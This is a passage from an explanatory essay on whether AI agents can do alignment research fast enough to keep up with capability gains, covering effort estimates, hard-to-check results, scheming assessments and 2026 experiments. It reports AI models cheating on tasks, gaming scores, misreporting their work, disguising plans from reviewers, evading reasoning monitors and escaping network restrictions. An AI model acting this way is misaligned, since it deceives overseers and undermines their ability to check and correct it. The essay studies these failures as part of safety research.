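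Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the 60% was far too pessimistic. He argued that by this stage, capability research will also need AI systems that have good judgement and do their best on tasks that are hard to check, so companies will have a strong reason to build them. Greenblatt replied that alignment research may require more commitment to its purpose than capability research, as may also be true for human employees, and that a large group of AI agents could drift into bad habits of thought that make it disastrous at aligning AI while it remains productive at building it.

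Greenblatt later added a note that 60% was too pessimistic, but said he didn't know what he thought overall. If the figure were 40%, the overall chance of failure under default allocation would fall from 70% to 55%. The 60% also included the chance that a company's safety team wouldn't seriously attempt a handoff, which is separate from how hard alignment is and which more labour wouldn't fix.

### How the requirement could grow with capability

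The work after handoff could be spread over successive generations of AI in different ways, which a single total doesn't show. Alignment might get only slightly harder as AI improves, because more capable systems understand instructions and human values better and few new problems appear. Or the difficulty might rise steeply, because more capable systems become more likely to deceive people and resist being changed, and old problems, such as learning the wrong goal from training, persist or get worse.

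In every row of the invented example below, aligning the first successor takes 10,000 agent-years. The rows differ only in how much more labour each further step takes than the one before.

| Labour for each further step | Total for 5 steps | Total for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% | 61,000 agent-years | 159,000 agent-years |
| Doubles | 310,000 | 10.2 million |
| Quadruples | 3.4 million | 3.5 billion |

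Someone who measured only the first step couldn't tell these worlds apart. After ten steps, Greenblatt's 2 million agent-years would still be more than ten times the total in the first row. In the last row, they would run out during the fifth step. Later systems will do more and better work than earlier ones, but if the labour needed grows steeply enough from step to step, the only way for alignment to keep up with capability is to slow capability down.

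The total also depends on where the chain can stop. Someone who thinks a moderately superhuman AI could end the danger, for example by helping people prevent anyone else from building an unsafe one, may count only five steps. Someone who expects AI development to continue to superintelligence may count ten or more. Even if they agree on how fast the difficulty rises, their estimates of the labour could differ thirtyfold, as in the middle row.

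Greenblatt's guess depends on the difficulty eventually rising less steeply. His 2 million agent-years are meant to produce a method that keeps working, so that each new successor needs little extra research. If no such method exists, or if finding it takes insights that the first generations of AI can't reach, no fixed amount of labour is enough.

The labour that alignment needs is probably also related to the labour that capability needs. In the comments on Raemon's essay, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that if extra labour brings quickly diminishing returns in capability research, it probably does so in safety research too. Greenblatt mostly agreed, because the two fields can have the same obstacles. For instance, if researchers can learn little about large AI systems from small experiments, work that relies on such experiments is slower in both fields.

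Suppose a capability step takes 1 million agent-years in one world and 10 million in another, and extending alignment takes half as much in each. The labour needed for alignment differs tenfold, but the ratio of alignment labour to capability labour is 0.5 in both. If the two amounts rise together like this, people may be able to estimate the ratio better than either amount. They would not rise together if intelligence has a small, simple core, as Rogero believes. Greenblatt points out that researchers might then find the core with little work, while alignment stayed as hard as ever or became harder.

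## Does more effort help when results are hard to check?

Anyone who estimates the work in agent-years assumes that more research brings a solution closer, but that is true only if someone can tell good research from bad. If a million AI agents produce ten thousand proposals for aligning a successor and nobody can tell which ones work, adding another million agents will only produce more proposals that nobody can evaluate.

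### A system that can build its successor but not align it

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, applied this problem to chains of AI systems that each build their successor. For the sake of argument, he assumed that human-level AI is two to four years away and will look much like current models, which he doesn't usually believe. He considers current models mostly aligned, so the first system in the chain might be aligned too. He still expects the chain to reach a system that can build its successor but not align it, because progress on alignment is harder to verify than progress on capability, and verifying it gets harder as the systems get smarter.

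Gao suggests testing whether a system is superintelligent by asking it to make a trillion dollars or put a big glowing X on the Moon. It might cheat, perhaps by hacking the bank, but a system that can fool people about this must be very capable anyway. A system that passes an alignment test, by contrast, may be aligned or may be good at fooling the testers, and the better it is at fooling them, the harder it is to tell which.

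A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research gave a business example. Someone gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account, wait a year and find no sign of lawbreaking. They can judge the result without understanding anything the AI did. This works for business because a bad plan eventually shows up as missing money, but it doesn't work for alignment because if the AI seizes control, nobody will be able to withhold the reward.

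Gao doesn't claim that capability is easy to measure. Developers push benchmark scores up until the scores stop meaning much, and he remarks that nobody will think an AI is as capable as someone with a PhD just because it has solved every PhD-level test. The trillion-dollar test would identify a superintelligence, but a developer can't use it to check whether this month's model is slightly better than last month's. Since a chain of successors may have many small steps, capability researchers could also often be unsure whether they are making progress.

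He also thinks extra effort could help if developers aimed for a property that guarantees alignment and is easier to check than alignment itself. This might be something like a formal explanation of what a network is doing, or a proof that a system is safe. Such a property might be extremely hard to achieve, but developers could start with weaker versions and would know when they were getting closer. Suppose alignment alone would take half as much work as capability, and the checkable property takes twenty times as much work as alignment. The effort ratio is then 10. That is a lot of work, but a company could at least tell when it had finished.

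### Mistakes that nobody notices

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what happens when researchers wrongly believe they have finished. In the paper's model of automated research, humans and many copies of one AI agent study how to align the next agent. They end with an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the next agent, which helps assess its own successor.

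The paper is about honest agents that make mistakes nobody notices, leading the developer to confidently deploy a misaligned successor. It sets aside cases where the agents sabotage the research or where the team knows it has found no solution.

These mistakes come from what the paper calls "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can easily recognise a bus in a photograph, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes something look like one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people systematically misjudge the results. In the nineteenth century, for example, most physicists believed without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

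Alignment researchers may have to succeed on the first try, without the decades of repeated testing that let physicists correct their mistakes.

Safety researchers can't measure alignment directly, because that would mean giving a powerful system a real opportunity to do serious harm and watching what it does. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, probes of a model's internal activity, or experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Even when a program can score such an experiment automatically, someone must judge what the score implies about the system they care about. Capability researchers have an easier time, because they can usually train a model, run a benchmark, change something and try again.

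### Ten papers and one assumption

Combining the evidence is also hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that AI agents have written ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten can be wrong.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance before any testing that the successor is a schemer. A successor that isn't scheming passes every test, while a schemer passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten of them. A successor that passes all ten therefore has only about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer.

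Now suppose that all ten tests depend on the assumption that a schemer's written reasoning would give it away, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is false, a schemer passes all ten tests. The probability that a schemer passes them all is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,024), or about 10%. The chance that the successor is a schemer, given that it passed, is about 9%, more than ninety times as high as before.

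| Tests passed | Chance of scheming, independent tests | Chance of scheming, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9% |

If the tests all depend on the assumption, running ninety more achieves almost nothing. One extra test that doesn't depend on it would reduce the chance of scheming from 9% to about 5%, even if that test were otherwise no better than the others. Research that cut the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1%. More effort can therefore help a great deal, but only if somebody has noticed the assumption.

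That may be difficult in practice. Agents trained in the same way share biases, and so do human reviewers. Papers can also depend on each other in ways that don't show up when they are compared two at a time. Results that all depend on an agent being unable to do something can fail together if a new agent learns to do it. A developer could simplify the job by asking an agent to select the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's selection.

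### Why mistakes by AI may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make the same mistakes as their colleagues, but Bowkis et al. give five reasons why mistakes would be harder to find in research done by AIs.

First, developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that people don't notice. Second, agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test can learn that it is being tested, and a human reviewer might never think to check the file's name. Third, copies of one model are more alike than human researchers are, so their mistakes are more closely correlated. Fourth, agents produce so much research that it becomes harder to trace how the results depend on each other, and reviewers may have to rush. Fifth, a method for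 aligning superintelligence might rest on arguments that no human can follow.

A company can deal with some of this by spending more. It can hire more reviewers to handle the volume, or use models from several developers so that their mistakes are less alike. But more training against the same reviewers would make the remaining mistakes harder to see, and extra reviewers don't help if none of them can understand the argument. The paper doesn't estimate how large any of these effects is. AI reviewers might also catch mistakes that human reviewers miss, which would offset some of these problems.

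### Cheating and false claims in current models

Current models misreport their work, especially on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests of models on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from 2026, falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This is easy to catch because the testers know that the task can't be done.

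In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for work that is harder to check. The models often stopped early, said they had finished and played down problems. On some kinds of very difficult task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. He suspects that their training rewarded work that looked good, and he doesn't think they were sabotaging his work.

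Greenblatt also had other copies of the AI review the work. This helped, but the reviewers sometimes failed to catch misleading write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. With instructions and reviews tailored to the problem, he largely solved one part of it and about half solved another. He thinks this behaviour currently slows safety research only a little more than capability research. He expects the difference to grow, because companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem where customers can see it and weaker reasons to fix it on confusing questions about alignment.

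Newer models do better on some published measures. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card (the safety document for a new model), reports that Claude Fable 5 summarised its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when faced with a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and its successor Astra never did. These tests measure different things from the tests of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so we can't combine the figures into a single trend.

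The improvement is evidence that developers can train away misbehaviour they know how to detect. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there.

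In April 2026, Greenblatt forecast a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be much smaller within a year on work of similar relative difficulty. He thought similar problems would very likely continue on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. He would expect good scores on tests with known answers, so those scores do little to settle whether he is right about tasks that are hard to check.

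### Does capability research have the same problem?

Rohin Shah replied to Greenblatt that capability research will also need good judgement on hard-to-check tasks by the time of handoff. Greenblatt said that capability researchers get much better feedback on their work. Shah agreed that this was true now, but mainly because capability researchers can experiment on the systems they want to improve, while alignment researchers are mostly waiting for the systems they worry about. Many of those systems will exist by handoff.

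Greenblatt answered that scheming would still be harder to study. Suppose a deferable AI wants to know whether a much more capable system is scheming. A schemer tries to avoid detection, so if an experiment finds no scheming, either the system isn't scheming or it hid the evidence. Greenblatt agreed that having capable AI systems to experiment on makes this much easier, but he thought the feedback would remain worse than in capability research.

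Shah accepted this for research into what causes scheming. He added that such research probably won't involve very long tasks, which give slow feedback, whereas capability research probably will. He also pointed out that much alignment work doesn't need real schemers. Researchers can develop ways for AI to help people judge difficult work, study how neural networks function, or test safeguards on models they have instructed or trained to be malicious.

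They also disagreed about the danger that a large society of AI agents could drift into bad habits. Shah asked why this should harm alignment research more than capability research. Greenblatt replied that it doesn't have to. If only alignment research goes wrong in 10% of cases, and only capability research goes wrong in another 10%, the alignment cases still add about 10 percentage points to the risk of takeover. Shah thought 20% was very high for the chance that exactly one goes wrong, because whatever harms one would often harm the other.

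If Shah is right, both kinds of research take more effort when results are hard to check, and the ratio between them may not change much. Greenblatt's objection applies to a smaller part of alignment research, but developers can't skip that part. Before they deploy a successor, they need to know whether that system is scheming, and experiments on models that misbehave on command provide only indirect evidence of this.

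### Training AI to reason carefully

Josh Clymer, who argued that a chain of small steps could work, also proposes a way to train AI to do research that people can't evaluate. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025) responds to a worry that he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes to Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. People want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves. If they train an AI on their own opinions of good research, it may learn to repeat their mistakes.

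Yudkowsky illustrated the worry with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Suppose that in 2020 it had wanted an AI to say honestly whether its expectation of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. Suppose also that the judges of its essay contests for criticism of its views always gave the prize to someone who told them the risk was even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to reassure them.

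Clymer proposes grading how an AI reaches its conclusions. Graders would look at how well it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who help a stone keep gliding in the right direction but don't place it on the target. To avoid rewarding the AI for agreeing with the graders, developers would choose questions on which graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether to legalise guns. They would train several AI systems in slightly different ways. When the developers had to decide whether to deploy a model, these systems would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the question and give a combined answer.

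Developers could test the method by training an AI only on data from before 2020, then checking whether it can rediscover major research results, including results in alignment, and forecast later events better than people can. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar experiments with research finished after a model's training data ends. Clymer asks only for better answers than people would reach without the AI.

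The method depends on AI systems already trying to do the job honestly, and continuing to try when the research becomes too hard for people to grade. Clymer calls this the method's main weakness. A system that wants approval could reason carefully only while the graders can tell the difference. He hopes that a varied group of AI systems would notice and correct one another's lapses. When a commenter doubted this, Clymer replied that human institutions also contain people with conflicting goals, yet often move in reasonable directions over time. The commenter answered that most groups of people who set out to solve alignment would eventually turn to something else, and that AI systems' goals could change in stranger ways than people's.

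Bowkis and colleagues raise another problem with any plan to train an AI on easy tasks and rely on that training for hard ones. Suppose developers train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping this will help it design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI has learned the wrong thing, and developers can't find out by grading its new designs because they don't know how to grade them.

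Another approach, "scalable oversight", uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. A developer might split a hard question into easier ones, or have two AI systems debate it and ask a person to decide the crucial point. This makes the work easier to check if people judge the smaller questions more reliably than the large one. But some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge. Someone also has to combine the answers, which brings back the problem of the ten papers if the answers share a hidden assumption.

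### Philosophical questions

Clymer's test works for questions whose answers eventually become known. One of Gao's readers objected that alignment probably involves difficult philosophical problems, which have no accepted test. People would then have to verify the philosophy in any solution to alignment, which would first require understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good. The reader thought even the largest plausible effort was unlikely to produce that understanding in two to four years, given how slowly comparable fields have progressed.

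Withholding everything after 2020 doesn't help here, because there is no agreed list of philosophical problems that people have solved since then. Comparing several AI systems may not help either. A commenter on another of Clymer's essays pointed out that two systems might disagree about a moral question because both reason well and there is more than one good answer, or because both reason badly. Clymer thinks developers can mostly avoid such questions by training AI systems to follow instructions. The commenter replied that these systems are supposed to take over almost all decisions about building their successors, and some of those decisions will require moral judgement.

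Gao responded that people will have to use the reasoning they already have to judge any solution, including any argument for adopting a new way of reasoning. The best they could hope for is what thoughtful people would conclude given enough time. In principle, someone could simulate a group of such people and let them think for a very long time. Others would then only have to check that the simulation was accurate. The reader objected that this requires either understanding how the relevant part of human reasoning works or copying human minds into computers, which nobody is on track to do in a few years.

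Carlsmith limits the objection by separating research that experiments can test from "conceptual" research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks much of alignment research is like biology or physics, where people are fairly good at telling good work from bad, and much better than they are in philosophy or in predicting the distant future. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI that does alignment research at the level of top human experts without first making major conceptual advances that they can't test. He expects safe superintelligence to require such advances, and would use automated experimental research to find better ways of checking them. If he is right, the philosophical objection applies mainly to later steps in the chain.

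### What checking does to the effort ratio

Suppose a capability step takes 1,000 researcher-years and aligning the successor takes 200, so the effort ratio is 0.2 before anyone checks the work. The alignment research contains 100 serious mistakes, and each round of review takes 100 researcher-years and finds half of those that remain. Seven rounds leave fewer than one mistake on average and bring the alignment total to 900 researcher-years, which raises the ratio to 0.9. If capability research needs just as much checking relative to its size, as Shah's argument suggests it might, the capability step takes 4,500 researcher-years and the ratio returns to 0.2.

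Now suppose that the reviewers can't recognise 10 of the 100 mistakes. Seven rounds of review leave about 11 mistakes, and seventy rounds leave 10. If even one of those 10 could be fatal, no amount of this kind of review is enough, and the effort ratio has no upper limit. Developers would have to find a better method of review or pursue a stronger property that they can check, as Gao suggests. But they may not realise that they need to, because the reviews look almost the same as they would if reviewers could recognise every mistake. In both cases, each round finds about half as many mistakes as the one before, until a round finds none.

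## What experiments and recent models show

Researchers can measure how much work alignment takes by giving some of it to AI agents and counting the hours. Researchers at Anthropic, or working with it, published two such experiments in 2026. Both used "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments on their own. The researchers chose problems whose results a program could score, so the agents could always check whether they were making progress.

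### Learning from a weaker teacher

People will eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a stand-in for this problem, in which a small, weak model labels training examples for a larger, stronger one and gets some of them wrong. A good training method lets the stronger model use what it has already learned to do better than the weak one.

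The score is called "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. With the invented percentages above, a student at 0.23 would be right 64.6% of the time, and one at 0.97 would be right 79.4% of the time. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in compute and API calls, or $22 per agent-hour.

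The agents put in much more time than the people did. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days do 112 hours of work, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in the second experiment, that time would have cost $16,800, so the two efforts cost roughly the same. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the existing methods and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked.

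People also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers.

The best method also worked on two tasks the agents had not practised on, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

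The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 on the original task, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The method prompts the strong model for its preferred answer in several wordings, uses the replies to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, and trains the student on the corrected labels. On Sonnet 4 it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues tried only this one method, and they suspect that they asked for the preferences in too simple a way. But they also found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

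The agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so the student model didn't need its teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to see whether they worked. Some trained many copies of a model with different random settings and kept the one that happened to score best. Others extracted the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the tests, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

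The $18,000 doesn't include the time people spent building the tests, noticing the tricks and disqualifying the results. Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. It is also unclear how many results of this size would be needed for alignment. The agents did 0.4 years of work, at 2,000 working hours a year, while Greenblatt guessed that alignment would need 2 million agent-years after handoff.

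### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a job closer to what AI companies do before they release a model. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

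To prevent a repeat of the earlier cheating, the researchers had the agents submit trained models and never showed them the test questions. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and failing to improve on any one reduced the whole score to zero. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and forbade the agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

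On all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents did not know about. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also usually helped in a separate audit, in which an AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model in conversations of one, three or five turns. But when agents practised on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

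These methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two runs on flattery with the complete set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in API charges, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Excluding computing time for training, five agents would cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

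Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them. The agents made around 150 scored attempts at each failure, and only the best one counted. Taking the best score exaggerates how good that attempt was, since some of its lead is luck. If 150 methods all had a true score of 20, and random error typically moved each measured score up or down by 3, the best would score about 28.

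The average of 6.4 hours includes three failures for which no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents averaged 8.6 hours. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and more reason to care about the result, might have had better ideas. The 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

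A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and the researchers excluded them. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data that imitated a test, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer (some attempts involved more than one trick). None of the excluded methods was the one the researchers reported for a failure. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final check, so Bowkis and colleagues' worry that copies of a model share mistakes applies here too.

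### A model that aligns a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a step in a chain of successors. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable (158 versus 156 on Epoch's capability index). The early version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

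Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 datasets. The best contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on the audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Published alignment recipes for other models use far more data. Tülu 3, for example, used about 300,000 pairs of answers, 125 times as many.

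This alignment seems to have taken little work, and it is the best evidence here that a model can do some of the work of aligning a system stronger than itself. But Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems besides these ten, so the comparison with 72% makes the small dataset look more efficient than it is. Sonnet 5 also optimised for the same audit that produced the 65%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks. The last seven points might also take more work than all the earlier ones.

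### Agents that train more capable models

The closest capability experiments concern post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a base model, which had not yet been post-trained, and ten hours with a single GPU to improve the model's score on one test. The 28 tasks paired each of four small models with each of seven tests.

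The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own released versions of the models scored 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap. Even that figure may overstate the agent's progress, because the base models scored 18.1% after just being shown a few worked examples. All 28 tasks cost $600 to $750 in API charges and up to $840 in GPU time, or a little over $50 each.

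Agents did better on narrow targets. One trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent worked only on that test, while Google wanted a model that was good at many things. Some agents cheated here too, by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training their own.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) set a broader task with a much larger budget. Over six days in autumn 2026, ten agents, each running on a different model or version, tried to turn the same NVIDIA base model into the best general assistant they could. Each agent had up to 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of API credit. The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, used 761 GPU-hours and $288. Across 12 tests, it closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant.

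In blind comparisons of answers by human raters, the agent's model scored level with NVIDIA's after Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's model was slightly ahead. In a second round, after the agents had trained their models further on people's votes, NVIDIA's model won 39 of 65 direct comparisons with the Astra-trained model and lost 18.

Spending more did not reliably produce a better model. The agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash closed 41% of the gap using 19 GPU-hours and $7, and stopped after 12 hours. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash closed the same share using 999 GPU-hours and $116.

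The instructions did not mention safety, so the experiment also gives a small indication of how much alignment comes without separate effort. Seven of the ten models gave less useful help with harmful requests than the base model did, perhaps because the public training data already included examples of refusing. The other three gave more, and refused between 54% and 64% of the requests, while NVIDIA's assistant refused 99%. In the second round, the harmful help score of one of the seven rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The safety gained from ordinary training therefore varied a lot between agents and did not always last.

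### Comparing the two kinds of result

Claude Opus 4.6 did the work in the weak-to-strong experiment and was also the best agent in the first capability experiment. In one it recovered four times as much of the gap as people had, and in the other it scored less than half as well as models that people had trained. This might suggest that AI is better at alignment research than at capability research, but the human effort was completely different:

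| Task | Best AI result | Human result | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from a weak teacher | 0.97 of the gap | 0.23 of the gap | Two people for seven days |
| Reduce known alignment failures | Beat the best human idea on all seven failures compared | Best of the submitted ideas | Up to eight hours per idea, no feedback |
| Improve on one test | 23.2% average score | 51.1% average score | Professional teams, with thousands of GPU-hours |
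| Train a general assistant | 76% of the gap | 100% of the gap, by definition | NVIDIA's finished product |

In the alignment experiments, the agents competed with a week's work by two people and with ideas that took at most eight hours each, whereas in the capability experiments they competed with products that companies had spent a lot of time and money on. A fair test would give people and agents the same time, tools and feedback on both kinds of task.

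Comparing costs doesn't work either. Rank and colleagues assume that an hour on a leading GPU costs $2.50 to $3. At that price, the GPT-6 Astra agent spent about $2,400 in total on its assistant, which was a capability task. The weak-to-strong alignment experiment cost $18,000, or 7.5 times as much. On the same GPU price assumptions, a full 48-hour search for a way to reduce one alignment failure costs at most about $1,700, or 0.7 times as much as the capability task. The ratio changes tenfold depending on which alignment task we choose, and there is no reason to think either one matches the size of the capability task.

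Neither figure measures the relative effort of safety and capability work in a chain of successors. That would require building a system beyond the current best and making it as trustworthy as the old one. The agents in these experiments were either catching up with existing models or improving scores on known alignment problems. In the alignment experiments, well-defined tasks on present models cost hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars each, plus the human work of defining them.

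This result still counts against the idea that alignment research always needs rare human insight, since agents produced methods that worked on new tests without a person choosing the approach. It also gives some support to Rohin Shah's view that alignment researchers can get good feedback once they have suitable systems to experiment on. But the agents could make progress because someone had already defined a score for the problem. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled also concerns well-specified tasks, so we have little evidence on either side about research that is hard to check.

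Even measurable alignment work may slow down as AI systems take on longer jobs. The five agents in the second experiment made about 150 attempts in 48 hours, or about 30 each, so each agent finished one roughly every hour and a half. If a failure showed up only after a model had worked for three days, 30 attempts in a row would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. But capability researchers who want models to do longer jobs will face some of the same delay.

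### GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment work can also delay the release of a leading model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would hold the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported its work.

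The model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If greater persistence was the cause, an improvement in capability had undone some earlier alignment work, and developers may have to redo such work each time they make a model more persistent. Training a model to be persistent but obedient would also be hard to classify as alignment work or capability work, since customers want both qualities.

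OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a general idea of the extra work. The company now prepares "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, but it has not quantified the staff or compute they take.

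We can't work out that number from the two months, which could mean ten people retraining the model for a week or several hundred working on it the whole time. Part of the delay may also have had nothing to do with GPT-6.1. On 20 September, a different model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models until it had "additional safeguards", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI cut off the models' internet access before resuming training, and had only recently resumed when GPT-6.2 came out. This was work on containing models, which can make training safer without making the models better aligned.

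OpenAI also improved the model's capabilities during the delay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at less than a third of the cost. Counting the whole delay as alignment work would therefore include some capability work.

It is also unclear how much better aligned the new model is. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because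 the tests become more misleading and the problem gets harder as models improve. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6, so the results don't show how far the company fixed GPT-6.1's faults.

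## Can aligned AI labour keep alignment ahead?

Once developers have aligned the first AI system that can take over the research, whether alignment keeps up with capability depends on the effort ratio and on how they divide AI labour between the two.

### The simplest condition

Call the labour that a capability step takes C, and the labour needed to extend alignment across it A. A company has L researcher-years of labour available each year and gives a share s of it to alignment. The capability work then takes C ÷ ((1 − s) × L) years, and the alignment work takes A ÷ (s × L) years. If both start together, alignment finishes in time when

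A ÷ C ≤ s ÷ (1 − s)

The left side is the effort ratio. If alignment gets a 5% share, the right side is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053, so alignment keeps up only if it takes at most 1/19 as much work as capability. If the effort ratio is R, alignment needs a share of at least R ÷ (1 + R).

| Effort ratio | Smallest share that keeps up | Capability step, compared with doing no alignment work |
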